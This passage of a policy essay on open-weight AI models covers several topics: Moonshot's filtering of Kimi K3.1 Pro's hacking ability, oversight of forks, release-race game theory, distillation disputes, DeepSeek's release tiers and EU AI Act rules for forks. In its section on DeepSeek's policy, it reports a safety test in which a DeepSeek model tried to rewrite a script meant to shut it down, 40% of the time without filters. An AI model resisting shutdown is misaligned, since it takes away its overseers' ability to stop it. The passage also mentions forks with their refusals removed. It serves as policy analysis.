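Moonshot used data filtering on a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. During training, the company found that the model was getting steadily better at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the text it used midway through training and to a set of security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed both and kept general coding tasks.

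Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In its internal test, the models had to produce working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts and the released model solved 81.0%, so the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model is still capable of attacking software, and it did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

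The cuts may have achieved so little because they came late in training. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro on its Kimi blog as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the new model would have inherited whatever K3 had learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the start.

Hacking is also harder to separate from useful skills. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses from the training data and still have a good general assistant, but a model with no understanding of how programs fail could hardly be good at debugging.

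AISI later found that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which confirms that the model kept a lot of skill despite the filtering. The finding can't show how much skill the filtering removed, because AISI compared the released model with a closed one, not with Moonshot's unfiltered version. The model also didn't refuse requests in those tests, which suggests that Moonshot added no effective refusals to back up the filtering.

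Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On the available evidence, it met this aim, because Mythos 5 was already months old when Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot had also said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, which fits AISI's result.

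However, the aim is easier to meet than it sounds, because the comparison is with the best closed models, whose makers can block requests and ban customers. K3.1 Pro did extend the frontier among models that anyone can download.

Moonshot's limit also rises whenever a closed developer makes progress, unlike the fixed threshold that OpenAI used for GPT-OSS. If OpenAI releases a model that is much better at hacking in January, Moonshot could publish an equally good one in April and still meet its aim.

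Moonshot argues that capability should spread gradually and that open models help people check old code that nobody else reviews. It deserves credit for publishing a comparison that makes its own safeguard look modest. China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before, which gave Moonshot another reason to show restraint.

A longer gap between a model's hosted launch and the release of its weights would give outside testers time to find a serious problem while the developer can still act on it. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on October 24 and promised the weights by November 4, so it had eleven days in which it could still have withheld them. AISI published its results on December 8, more than a month after that deadline. In July, by contrast, AISI and CAISI had tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out.

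### Who can still see misuse, and who can stop it?

After release, oversight passes from one company to many. Each of them sees part of what people do with the model.

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | Customers of its own service | Those customers' access, and its own next release |
| Model-sharing sites, such as Hugging Face | Uploads, descriptions, accounts and download counts | Further downloads from their own site |
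| Code-sharing sites, such as GitHub | Public programs that use a model | Further downloads of those programs |
| Hosts that sell access to a model | Accounts, prompts and answers | A request or a customer |
| Companies that rent out processors | Customers, payments and amount of computing | A customer's access to their machines |
| Companies that deploy a fork | How people and agents use their own product | Any use of that product |
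| Outside researchers | The weights and how the model behaves in tests | Nothing directly |

Hosts are in the most useful position because they see the requests. They could notice the forty questions about the hospital and close the account. They also matter more for the largest models, which few people can run on their own machines. Oversight is therefore weakest for small models, which run on a laptop, and somewhat stronger for the most capable ones.

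Companies that host open-weight models compete, so a customer banned by one can try another. Some sell access to models without safeguards. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and offers uncensored models through a paid service. Volunteers then made 73 repackaged copies of the commissioned model, so even an identifiable business added to the supply of models that nobody can monitor. A criminal who rents processors to run a model directly is harder to spot, because the rental company normally doesn't inspect what its customers run.

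A developer can use its licence to put some pressure on hosts. Moonshot, for example, could require monitoring in the separate agreements that large hosts of Kimi K3 must sign, but the requirement would not affect anyone who ignores the licence.

Model-sharing sites show what people publish but not what they do with it. Programs on GitHub can reveal more because their descriptions often state their purpose. 10a Labs found that 43% of the programs it studied mention Ollama, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. The number of new programs began to climb in mid-2025, months before the sharp rise in the number of models. By then, Ollama had made uncensored models easy to install. If registries stopped listing these models, they would probably discourage some casual developers, but determined ones could still install the files by hand.

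Companies that deploy forks can limit the damage a model can do, whatever its weights contain. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model", including an agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment. If a travel company lets its assistant only look up bookings, the assistant can't delete the customer database, even if all its refusals have been removed. These limits protect against accidents and outsiders who hijack the agent, but not against a deployer who wants to cause harm.

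### What outsiders learn from open weights

Open weights let researchers find problems that the developer missed or did not mention, without needing permission, though they can't stop anyone from misusing the model. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some closed providers give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Those academics can work on open models instead.

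Much of the evidence on safeguards depends on access to the weights. Because they had the weights, Hossain and colleagues could tamper with 21 models, and Rager and colleagues could test what compression did to R1 1776. With a closed model, outsiders usually have to rely on the tests that the company allows. Attackers can learn from the published research, but companies that deploy these models also learn from it not to rely on the models' refusals.

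Publishing a model's weights does not let outsiders check every claim about it. O'Brien and colleagues released both filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone can measure what their filter did. Anyone can test the released Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they would also need the uncut version to check how much Moonshot's cuts reduced its hacking skill. Moonshot can't publish that version without defeating the purpose of the cuts, though it could let AISI test it privately.

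## Does withholding release hand the lead to a rival?

Moonshot cut some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill before it published the weights. A more cautious developer could keep its weights private, but advocates of release warn that a rival would then publish a similar model and win the builders who want open weights. Chinese developers do publish strong models, for reasons of their own, and some companies have replaced closed American models with them. But there is much less evidence that a developer who withholds a model loses those builders permanently.

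### The race as a choice between two countries

Suppose countries A and B have equally good new models, and each must decide whether to publish its model's weights. In this example, which uses invented numbers, influence over the world's developers is worth 8 points in total. If both countries release or both withhold, each gets 4. If only one releases, it gets all 8. Releasing a model also helps criminals everywhere, so each country loses 3 points if one model is released and 4 if both are.

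| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −3, B gets 5 |
| A releases | A gets 5, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B releases, A gets 0 points by releasing and −3 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 5 by releasing and 4 by withholding. A does better by releasing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore release and get 0, although each would get 4 if both withheld. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

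A loses so much by withholding here because B releases anyway, B's model is as good as A's, and builders stay with whoever wins them over. If B would have withheld too, B gains nothing when A withholds, and A gives up only 1 extra point.

Suppose instead that B releases a much weaker model. Builders worth 6 points keep paying for A's closed model, and criminals gain so little that each country loses only 1 point, so A nets 5 by withholding. If A released its stronger model, it would win all 8 points, but the harm would rise to 4 and leave it with 4.

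Now suppose the models are equally good, but builders switch so easily that a country releasing alone gains only half a point from the other. If B releases, A gets 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 by withholding and 4 − 4 = 0 by releasing. Once a rival has released, A should therefore release only if

influence A would win back > extra harm to A from its own release.

In the original table, that comparison is 4 against 1.

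The table leaves out other benefits of open models, such as lower prices and easier research. If each release also gave both countries 5 points of these benefits, both would get 10 by releasing and there would be no dilemma. This is probably the case for most models, but the dilemma arises for models that would do a lot of harm.

An agreement can change the result. Suppose both countries promise to withhold, and a country that breaks the promise loses 2 points in trade. Releasing alone now earns 3 points instead of 5, less than the 4 for withholding, so each country does best by keeping its promise if it expects the other to do the same. Repetition can have a similar effect. A country that cheats gains 1 point once, but may lose 4 points in every later round if the other country responds by releasing too. Cheating is also easy to detect, because people can download a released model. But no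 penalty can recall the weights, and the agreement would have to include every country with a model close to the best.

In practice, companies usually decide whether to release a model. A company considers its own revenue but bears little of the harm from misuse, so it may release a model that its country would prefer to withhold. It may also withhold a harmless model because it earns more by selling access.

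### What happened as American companies released less

American companies did step back from open models as Chinese ones spread. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, cites Hugging Face's finding that Chinese developers published the biggest and strongest open model in nearly every month of the year to August. In June, Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, said in an article on the investment site Stockopedia that the Americans had moved to closed models and "now there are only Chinese models in open source." He exaggerated, since American and French developers still publish open models.

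The order of events fits poorly with the race claim. Qwen began to draw new forks away from Meta and Mistral in September 2024, while both companies were still publishing open models. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones in total downloads by the time the ATOM Project listed Meta among the companies contributing less. The American retreat may have sped up the shift but can't have started it.

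Nobody has separated the effect of American withholding from the effects of range, licences, quality and price, which changed at the same time. Alibaba published more than 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, so a builder could find one for a phone, a laptop or a server. DeepSeek and Alibaba used simple, permissive licences, while Llama's came with naming rules. Chinese models also improved greatly and were cheap. In August 2026 Zhipu charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash. Anthropic's Fable 5, a much stronger closed model, cost roughly $10 per million.

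Some individual decisions do fit the race claim. Two companies that wanted a model they could retrain chose Chinese ones. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters moved document-review tasks from Claude to a model it had built on Qwen. Harvey, a legal software company that OpenAI has invested in, used to customise closed American models but built its new model, Tenet, on Kimi K3. Harvey said Tenet beat Fable 5 on complex legal tasks.

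Builders could have chosen an American open model, but the recent ones from Thinking Machines Lab and Meta generally did not match Kimi K3's size or its appeal to developers. American companies had withheld their best models but released others. OpenAI published GPT-OSS in August 2025, and within about nine months it led two size classes. This suggests that OpenAI's earlier absence had helped its rivals, but also that an American company could return and win builders back.

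### Did American chip restrictions encourage Chinese openness?

The United States has also withheld chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examined whether chip restrictions made open AI software more attractive to Chinese developers. It covered four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, and new or tighter export controls in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

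The study counted how often people forked code projects on GitHub around each event. These forks are copies of software, much of it tools for language models, rather than modified models. Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American, or 143 and 12 extra forks a week per 1,000 projects. The study also compared these projects with software unrelated to language models, to allow for changes that affected all Chinese programming.

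Jin and colleagues used a crude method to guess each developer's region from the time of day, counting forks up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. If the hours are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. The study also covers only four events, and other news could have affected the counts. For example, DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and the release would have interested developers even without new chip rules.

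Jin and colleagues therefore describe an association, not a proven cause. They also found a sign of the same shift in research papers. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers gave relatively more attention to compression, efficient fine-tuning and other ways to save computing power. Chip restrictions are a plausible reason for this, though researchers everywhere had reasons to want cheaper models.

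If chip restrictions did encourage Chinese openness, American policy helped create the rival that advocates of release now want to counter. Chip controls could also have mixed results, because they may slow Chinese developers while giving them more reason to publish. But this wouldn't show that keeping American weights private also encouraged Chinese openness.

### A closed model that disappeared for 19 days

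In June 2026 the US government gave foreign buyers a new reason to distrust closed American models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 worldwide on June 9. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Fable's Return and Fallout*, researchers at Amazon then used it to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5.

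The reports of this order are well supported. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement and says a US official confirmed the letter. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

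Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic agreed to show future frontier models to federal authorities before release. That may make another sudden suspension less likely, but it gives the US government more say over when foreign customers get a model.

Several commentators expected lasting damage. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments and companies might conclude they should not build their future on American AI. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) makes a similar point about developers, whose main products the government can suspend with little warning. Accenture executive Marc Warner told Fortune (2026) that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea of an American cut-off before that weekend. The French telecoms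 company Orange said Europe needed AI that would "never be switched off on a whim", and compared running a Chinese model on European machines to buying a painting in China and taking it home.

Buyers reacted less dramatically. In the same Fortune article, 43% of respondents to a European survey still put cost and performance above sovereignty. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that Siemens uses DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European models, and that Renault also mixes Chinese, American and European suppliers. Both companies still use American AI, but can lose one supplier without stopping work.

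American spending data show no move away from Anthropic either. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, found that the share of its AI-buying customers who paid Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5%. The share paying for services that offer open models grew from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. That period includes months before the suspension, so the increase doesn't isolate the suspension's effect. Ramp's customers are also mostly American, and foreign buyers had more to fear.

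The suspension does show one risk of relying on closed models that the game above leaves out. The Commerce Department could cut off Fable 5's customers, but it could not have stopped a company from running a downloaded copy of Qwen on its own servers. Developers who withhold their weights may therefore lose some cautious customers even if their models are better.

### Why Chinese developers publish

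Chinese companies have good reasons to publish model weights whatever OpenAI or Anthropic does. One is a shortage of chips. Webster points out that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve their users while training their next models. If other companies host the model, the developer can gain users without buying all the processors needed to serve them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China has only 5% as much computing power as the United States.

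Trust is another reason to release weights. Li Zixuan of Zhipu said that American customers "just don't accept your API" when it comes from a Chinese company, but they may accept weights they can run themselves. Zhipu kept its best model closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds when the success of DeepSeek's R1 showed them that a company could become famous by giving away a model and then earn money from its API and partnerships.

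Publishing also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their hardware and software to a popular model without asking its developer. Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one from NVIDIA, so Chinese developers gain a lot whenever their models run better on domestic chips.

Even without an order from Beijing, Chinese developers may stop publishing their best models if free weights bring in too little revenue. Nolan cites a report that DeepSeek took in 475 million yuan, about $70 million, in the first seven months of 2026 and lost 715 million yuan. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from hosting Kimi K3. Alibaba kept the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed, then published its equivalent in the Qwen 3.8 series and asked outside hosts for a share of revenue. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed.

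The Chinese government has also encouraged openness. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) concluded that state support played a substantial part in the success of Chinese open models but was not the only cause. Some Chinese scholars hope these models will also bring influence over rules. Cheung and Wang quote the law professor Zhang Huibin, who argues that countries receiving high-performance open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". This is the Chinese version of the standard-setting argument, and it also needs evidence that forks keep the rules set by the original model's developer.

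### Will Beijing keep allowing it?

On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). He also called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that Chinese officials use "open source" loosely enough to include chip designs, so Beijing could restrict some model weights without contradicting Xi.

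Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would persuade Beijing to do so. Anyone who used a model to organise a protest would still have to reach people through platforms that the state monitors, and the most capable models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese systems or an experiment with a dangerous pathogen is more likely to change officials' minds. Even then, they could order developers to filter training data instead of banning publication.

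Beijing may also expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, because Chinese models are some months behind. That would give officials time to stop a Chinese release, but only if the Americans notice the danger and disclose it within those months.

In August, Webster asked what Beijing would do about an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 at attacking networks. Beijing evidently did not stop the release, though outsiders don't know whether officials asked for Moonshot's cuts or would have accepted the model without them. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little because few people can run them at a dangerous scale. That is less reassuring now that a successful simulated attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro costs about $42.

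Chinese experts have proposed stricter rules for more powerful models. At a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested simple registration for basic open-source technology, but security reviews and export controls for the most advanced. Developers would generally keep technology closed if it affected national security. Huang Li wants to bar the release of any weights that could help people make biological weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Kimi K3.1 Pro can find such weaknesses, so a strict version of Huang's rule would have barred the release of its weights.

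The Chinese government is considering export controls, and the Trivium China Podcast describes Beijing and Washington as squeezing Chinese open models "from opposite ends of the pipeline". If Beijing keeps the most capable models at home, an American company that withholds a similar model will lose fewer builders to Chinese rivals. Less capable Chinese models would probably continue to spread, because the proposed rules mostly don't cover them.

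### Distillation, and the argument over bans

Distillation may link the two countries' progress, which the race claim treats as independent. Suppose a follower could reach an ability of 70 by itself, and training on a leader's outputs closes two thirds of the remaining gap to the leader. If the leader sells access to a model at 100, the follower reaches 90. The leader then builds a model at 130.

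| What the leader does with its new model | Best model the follower can learn from | Follower's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it inside the company | 100 | 90 |
| Sells access but withholds the weights | 130 | 110 |
| Publishes the weights | 130 | 130, since it can copy the model itself |

If followers learn from the leader's models, withholding a model entirely can slow both sides. The follower can no longer learn from it, and the leader loses the revenue and user feedback that would help it build the next one. Withholding only the weights slows the follower less, because it can still query the hosted service. Releasing the weights helps the rival's developers most, so a country that does this can attract developers to build on its models but lose its lead in capability.

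How much distillation contributes to Chinese models' ability is disputed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July that large distillation operations bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. The White House has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, which left little time to train on its outputs. Moonshot might have obtained outputs in some other way or used them late in training, but most of Kimi K3's ability probably came from elsewhere.

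The companies that signed July's joint statement defend distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models. In the version Nvidia published, they accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a problem and ask for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against it. Amodei agrees with that request. The two sides disagree mainly about how serious the problem is, and each side's view fits its business. Anthropic loses sales to cheap models that imitate its own, while Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build models.

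American officials have considered going further. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to a trade blacklist in 2025, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use their models. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on the developers.

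On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing concerns about open weights. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that leading companies could use safety rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI and Google then joined the statement against premature restrictions, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not.

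Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not address the real danger, because criminals and hostile armies would ignore the ban. He wants to deny China advanced chips, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed.

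Amodei is right that such a ban would do little about misuse, and it would do little about influence abroad either. Thomson Reuters might have to replace its Qwen model, but AI Singapore could keep using Qwen, and American companies would lose a cheap option that their foreign competitors still had.

He also rejects the signatories' claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders. He argues that in biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories mostly discuss cybersecurity, where defenders can repair software quickly, so they don't answer his point about biology.

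### DeepSeek's conditions for release

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy for deciding which of its weights to release. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the company will assess four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. It will compare each model it considers releasing with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading models available only through a service.

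| Level | The candidate's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model is to a "red line", protective measures, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
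| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red line |

DeepSeek sets a separate level for each risk, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with mediocre overall scores could be L3 for biological weapons and L1 for everything else. Approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website does not cover publishing its weights, which requires a separate decision.

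DeepSeek must also test every candidate for open release without the filters that surround its hosted service, because people who download the weights won't have them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. The model tried to 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them.

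If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as safety, law and product. The company says the people who test models will be independent of those who manage releases, but both groups work for DeepSeek.

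The main weakness is that the levels depend on what other developers have published. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 85. A DeepSeek candidate that scores 65 is L2, so it needs the red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's candidate becomes L1 and needs neither, although it has not changed.

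The rule makes sense in terms of marginal risk, since criminals could already download the stronger model. But if Moonshot applies a similar rule, each company's releases can lower the requirements for the other's, and the small risks can add up. DeepSeek's policy does require staff to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. The red line could also stop the process, but the policy gives no fixed numbers for it, and an L1 model doesn't need the red-line analysis.

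The rule also gives American companies some influence over DeepSeek's decisions. If an American developer published a model that scored 80, DeepSeek could use its standard procedure to release one that scored 79. If the American developer withheld its model, DeepSeek's would still be L2. American restraint could therefore make DeepSeek more cautious without a treaty, if DeepSeek follows its policy. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that companies will always keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit.

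### What could change the race?

Hedlin wants the US government to help American companies compete through open models by making an advance market commitment, a promise to pay for a product that does not exist yet. The government would publish capability and safety standards and pay only American developers whose open models met them. He thinks it would have to offer tens of billions of dollars. If it set aside $20 billion for ten models, a developer that spent $1.5 billion on a qualifying model would make a $500 million profit before selling anything.

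Such a promise would help with investors' reluctance to fund a company that gives away its main product. But it would also make releasing dangerous models more attractive unless the safety standards were strict. For example, the government could require developers to filter dangerous material from the training data and let AISI or CAISI test the model before it pays.

Hedlin also suggests that federal agencies prefer secure American open models for work that requires customised models run on their own machines. This would cost less, since the agencies have to buy AI anyway, and it would give the models' developers steady customers. But it would have little effect on a builder in Jakarta choosing between Qwen and Llama.

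Hedlin's third proposal is for closed American developers to sell distillation rights, so that American open developers could legally train on their outputs. The open developers would catch up quickly, and the closed ones would be paid for outputs that others may already be using without permission. But few open developers could afford the rights. If OpenAI expected a free imitation to cost it $3 billion in sales, for example, it would want at least that much for them. Chinese developers could also download the resulting open models and learn from them, so the sales would do more to help American open models than to protect an American lead.

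Staged release, in which a company publishes the weights some months after the hosted launch, would reduce the harm while keeping some of the influence. The best open models are about 93 days behind the closed frontier, so an American leader that waited three months would publish about when its rivals caught up. It would lose some builders during the wait, but few permanently if they can switch as easily as DoorDash says it can. The wait achieves little unless the company would cancel the release if it found a serious problem.

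Mutual limits are the only proposal that would directly solve the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei argues that safety tests have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because they threaten it too. Hedlin suggests that the United States could share methods for making open models safer with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. That would help even without an agreement on releases, because safer Chinese models would reduce the harm to everyone.

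A limit on a few dangerous abilities seems easier to agree on than a limit on open models in general. It would not affect most releases, and China could accept it without giving up the benefits of openness. The two governments would still need to trust each other's tests and bring in other countries with strong developers, such as France. They would also need to define the limit by a fixed ability, such as completing an agreed set of simulated attacks, so that new releases could not raise it.

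## Whose rules apply to a fork?

No international limit on dangerous AI abilities exists yet, so a fork comes under the rules of each place where someone publishes, sells or uses it. Those rules mostly apply regardless of where the original model was made. A German hospital does not become subject to Chinese law by using a Chinese model, and Alibaba has the same duties in the EU as Meta. A model's origin matters most when a government is buying it or wants to keep technology in the country.

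Suppose a company in Ohio fine-tunes a DeepSeek model to summarise medical records and then looks for customers.

| Customer | Main AI rule | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| A German hospital | The EU AI Act | Supplying the product in the EU |
| An American federal civilian agency | An order that excludes products built on DeepSeek | The origin of the base model |
| A private American clinic | No federal ban; ordinary privacy and liability law | Use in the United States |
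| The Chinese public, through an app | China's rules for generative AI services | Offering a service to the public in China |

The federal agency's case is the only one in which DeepSeek's nationality determines the outcome. A country whose models are widely copied therefore has little control over the formal rules that their forks must follow.

### What the EU asks of a model's developer

The EU AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The "provider" is whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market under their own name, free or for money. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) confirm that the duties apply wherever the provider is based.

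A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1.

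Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and the requirement to appoint a representative. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that allows free use, modification and distribution. DeepSeek's MIT licence and Qwen's Apache licence appear to meet the licence condition. Kimi K3's probably does not, because it requires large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement. The exemption's conditions are easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires detailed information about the training data. Even an exempt developer must have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

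The exemption ends when a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion weights at a time, so it would reach that threshold after about 32 trillion tokens of training. Xiaomi used 27 trillion for a model of similar total size, so the largest open-weight models are probably near or above the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft.

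Some of these duties fit open weights badly. The provider has to keep assessing and reducing risk throughout the model's life, but it can't update copies on other people's machines. The European Commission refuses to accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk class, which is sensible when anyone can remove the safeguards.

A provider whose model crossed the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold can still argue that it falls short of the most advanced models. The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise as models improve, so an open-weight developer three months behind the closed frontier has some basis for this argument. But the developer bears the burden of proof, and Moonshot would have to explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking.

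### When does a fork's maker become a provider?

The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its main test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Take a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the original training took

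6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations,

and a third of that is 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A company that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens uses

6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations,

which is 50,000 times below the threshold. It would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

AI Singapore used about 1.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to adapt Qwen3-32B, about 1/120 of the test's threshold for that model. Cursor may have used nearly six times as much computation on Composer 2.5 as Moonshot had used on the Kimi base model. If so, Cursor used about 17 times the threshold amount and would be a provider wherever it offered Composer 2.5 in the EU.

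A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its changes and the new training data, according to the European Commission. The original provider keeps its own duties, so both companies may have to comply, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

The Commission had considered a much stricter rule. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which AI Singapore's fork would have exceeded about sixfold. The final guidelines instead compare each fork with its base model. The Commission's public guidance still used the one-third test in April 2026.

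If the modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* puts it at a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> if it doesn't. Because this threshold can be much lower, a developer's secrecy can create legal duties for the people who build on its model. If Alibaba had kept Qwen3-32B's training secret, AI Singapore's threshold could have fallen from 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, less than twice the amount AI Singapore used.

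### What the threshold leaves out

Computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a fork is. O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology knowledge out of a small model, then restored it with about 1/1,800 of the model's original training computation. The EU's threshold is one third, about 600 times as much. The model was too small for the EU's rules to apply, but a fork's maker who used the same proportion on a larger model would also fall far below the threshold. Removing refusals can take even less computation, and merging two forks or compressing one takes almost no training.

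Another reason many uploaders may be outside the rules is that the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they are free. That plainly includes a company that gives away a model to attract customers, but it may not include a hobbyist who uploads an uncensored copy under a pseudonym.

The Commission has a good reason for the high threshold. Hugging Face lists more than 134,000 forks of Qwen, most of them harmless and many made by individuals, and requiring documentation for each would create a lot of paperwork while improving safety very little. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold.

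The guidelines leave the Commission some room to act against a small but dangerous change. They call for a case-by-case assessment, and the underlying test is whether the fork's capabilities or risks changed significantly. The Commission could argue that a fork that restores deleted knowledge of viruses meets this test, however little compute it took. But under the Commission's own FAQ, modifiers become providers specifically when they use more than one third of the original model's training compute, so the fork's maker would have a strong reply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

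Whoever turns a model into a product has other duties. If the Ohio company sells its record summariser to the German hospital, the company is responsible for the finished system and DeepSeek for the model. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer can avoid responsibility for its model by explicitly excluding the EU market. In its terms for Llama 4, Meta withholds rights from companies based in the EU. A European company that wants such a model has to get permission or find another one. Whoever brings an excluded model to the EU market may take on the developer's duties.

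### Has Europe's list of risks spread to China?

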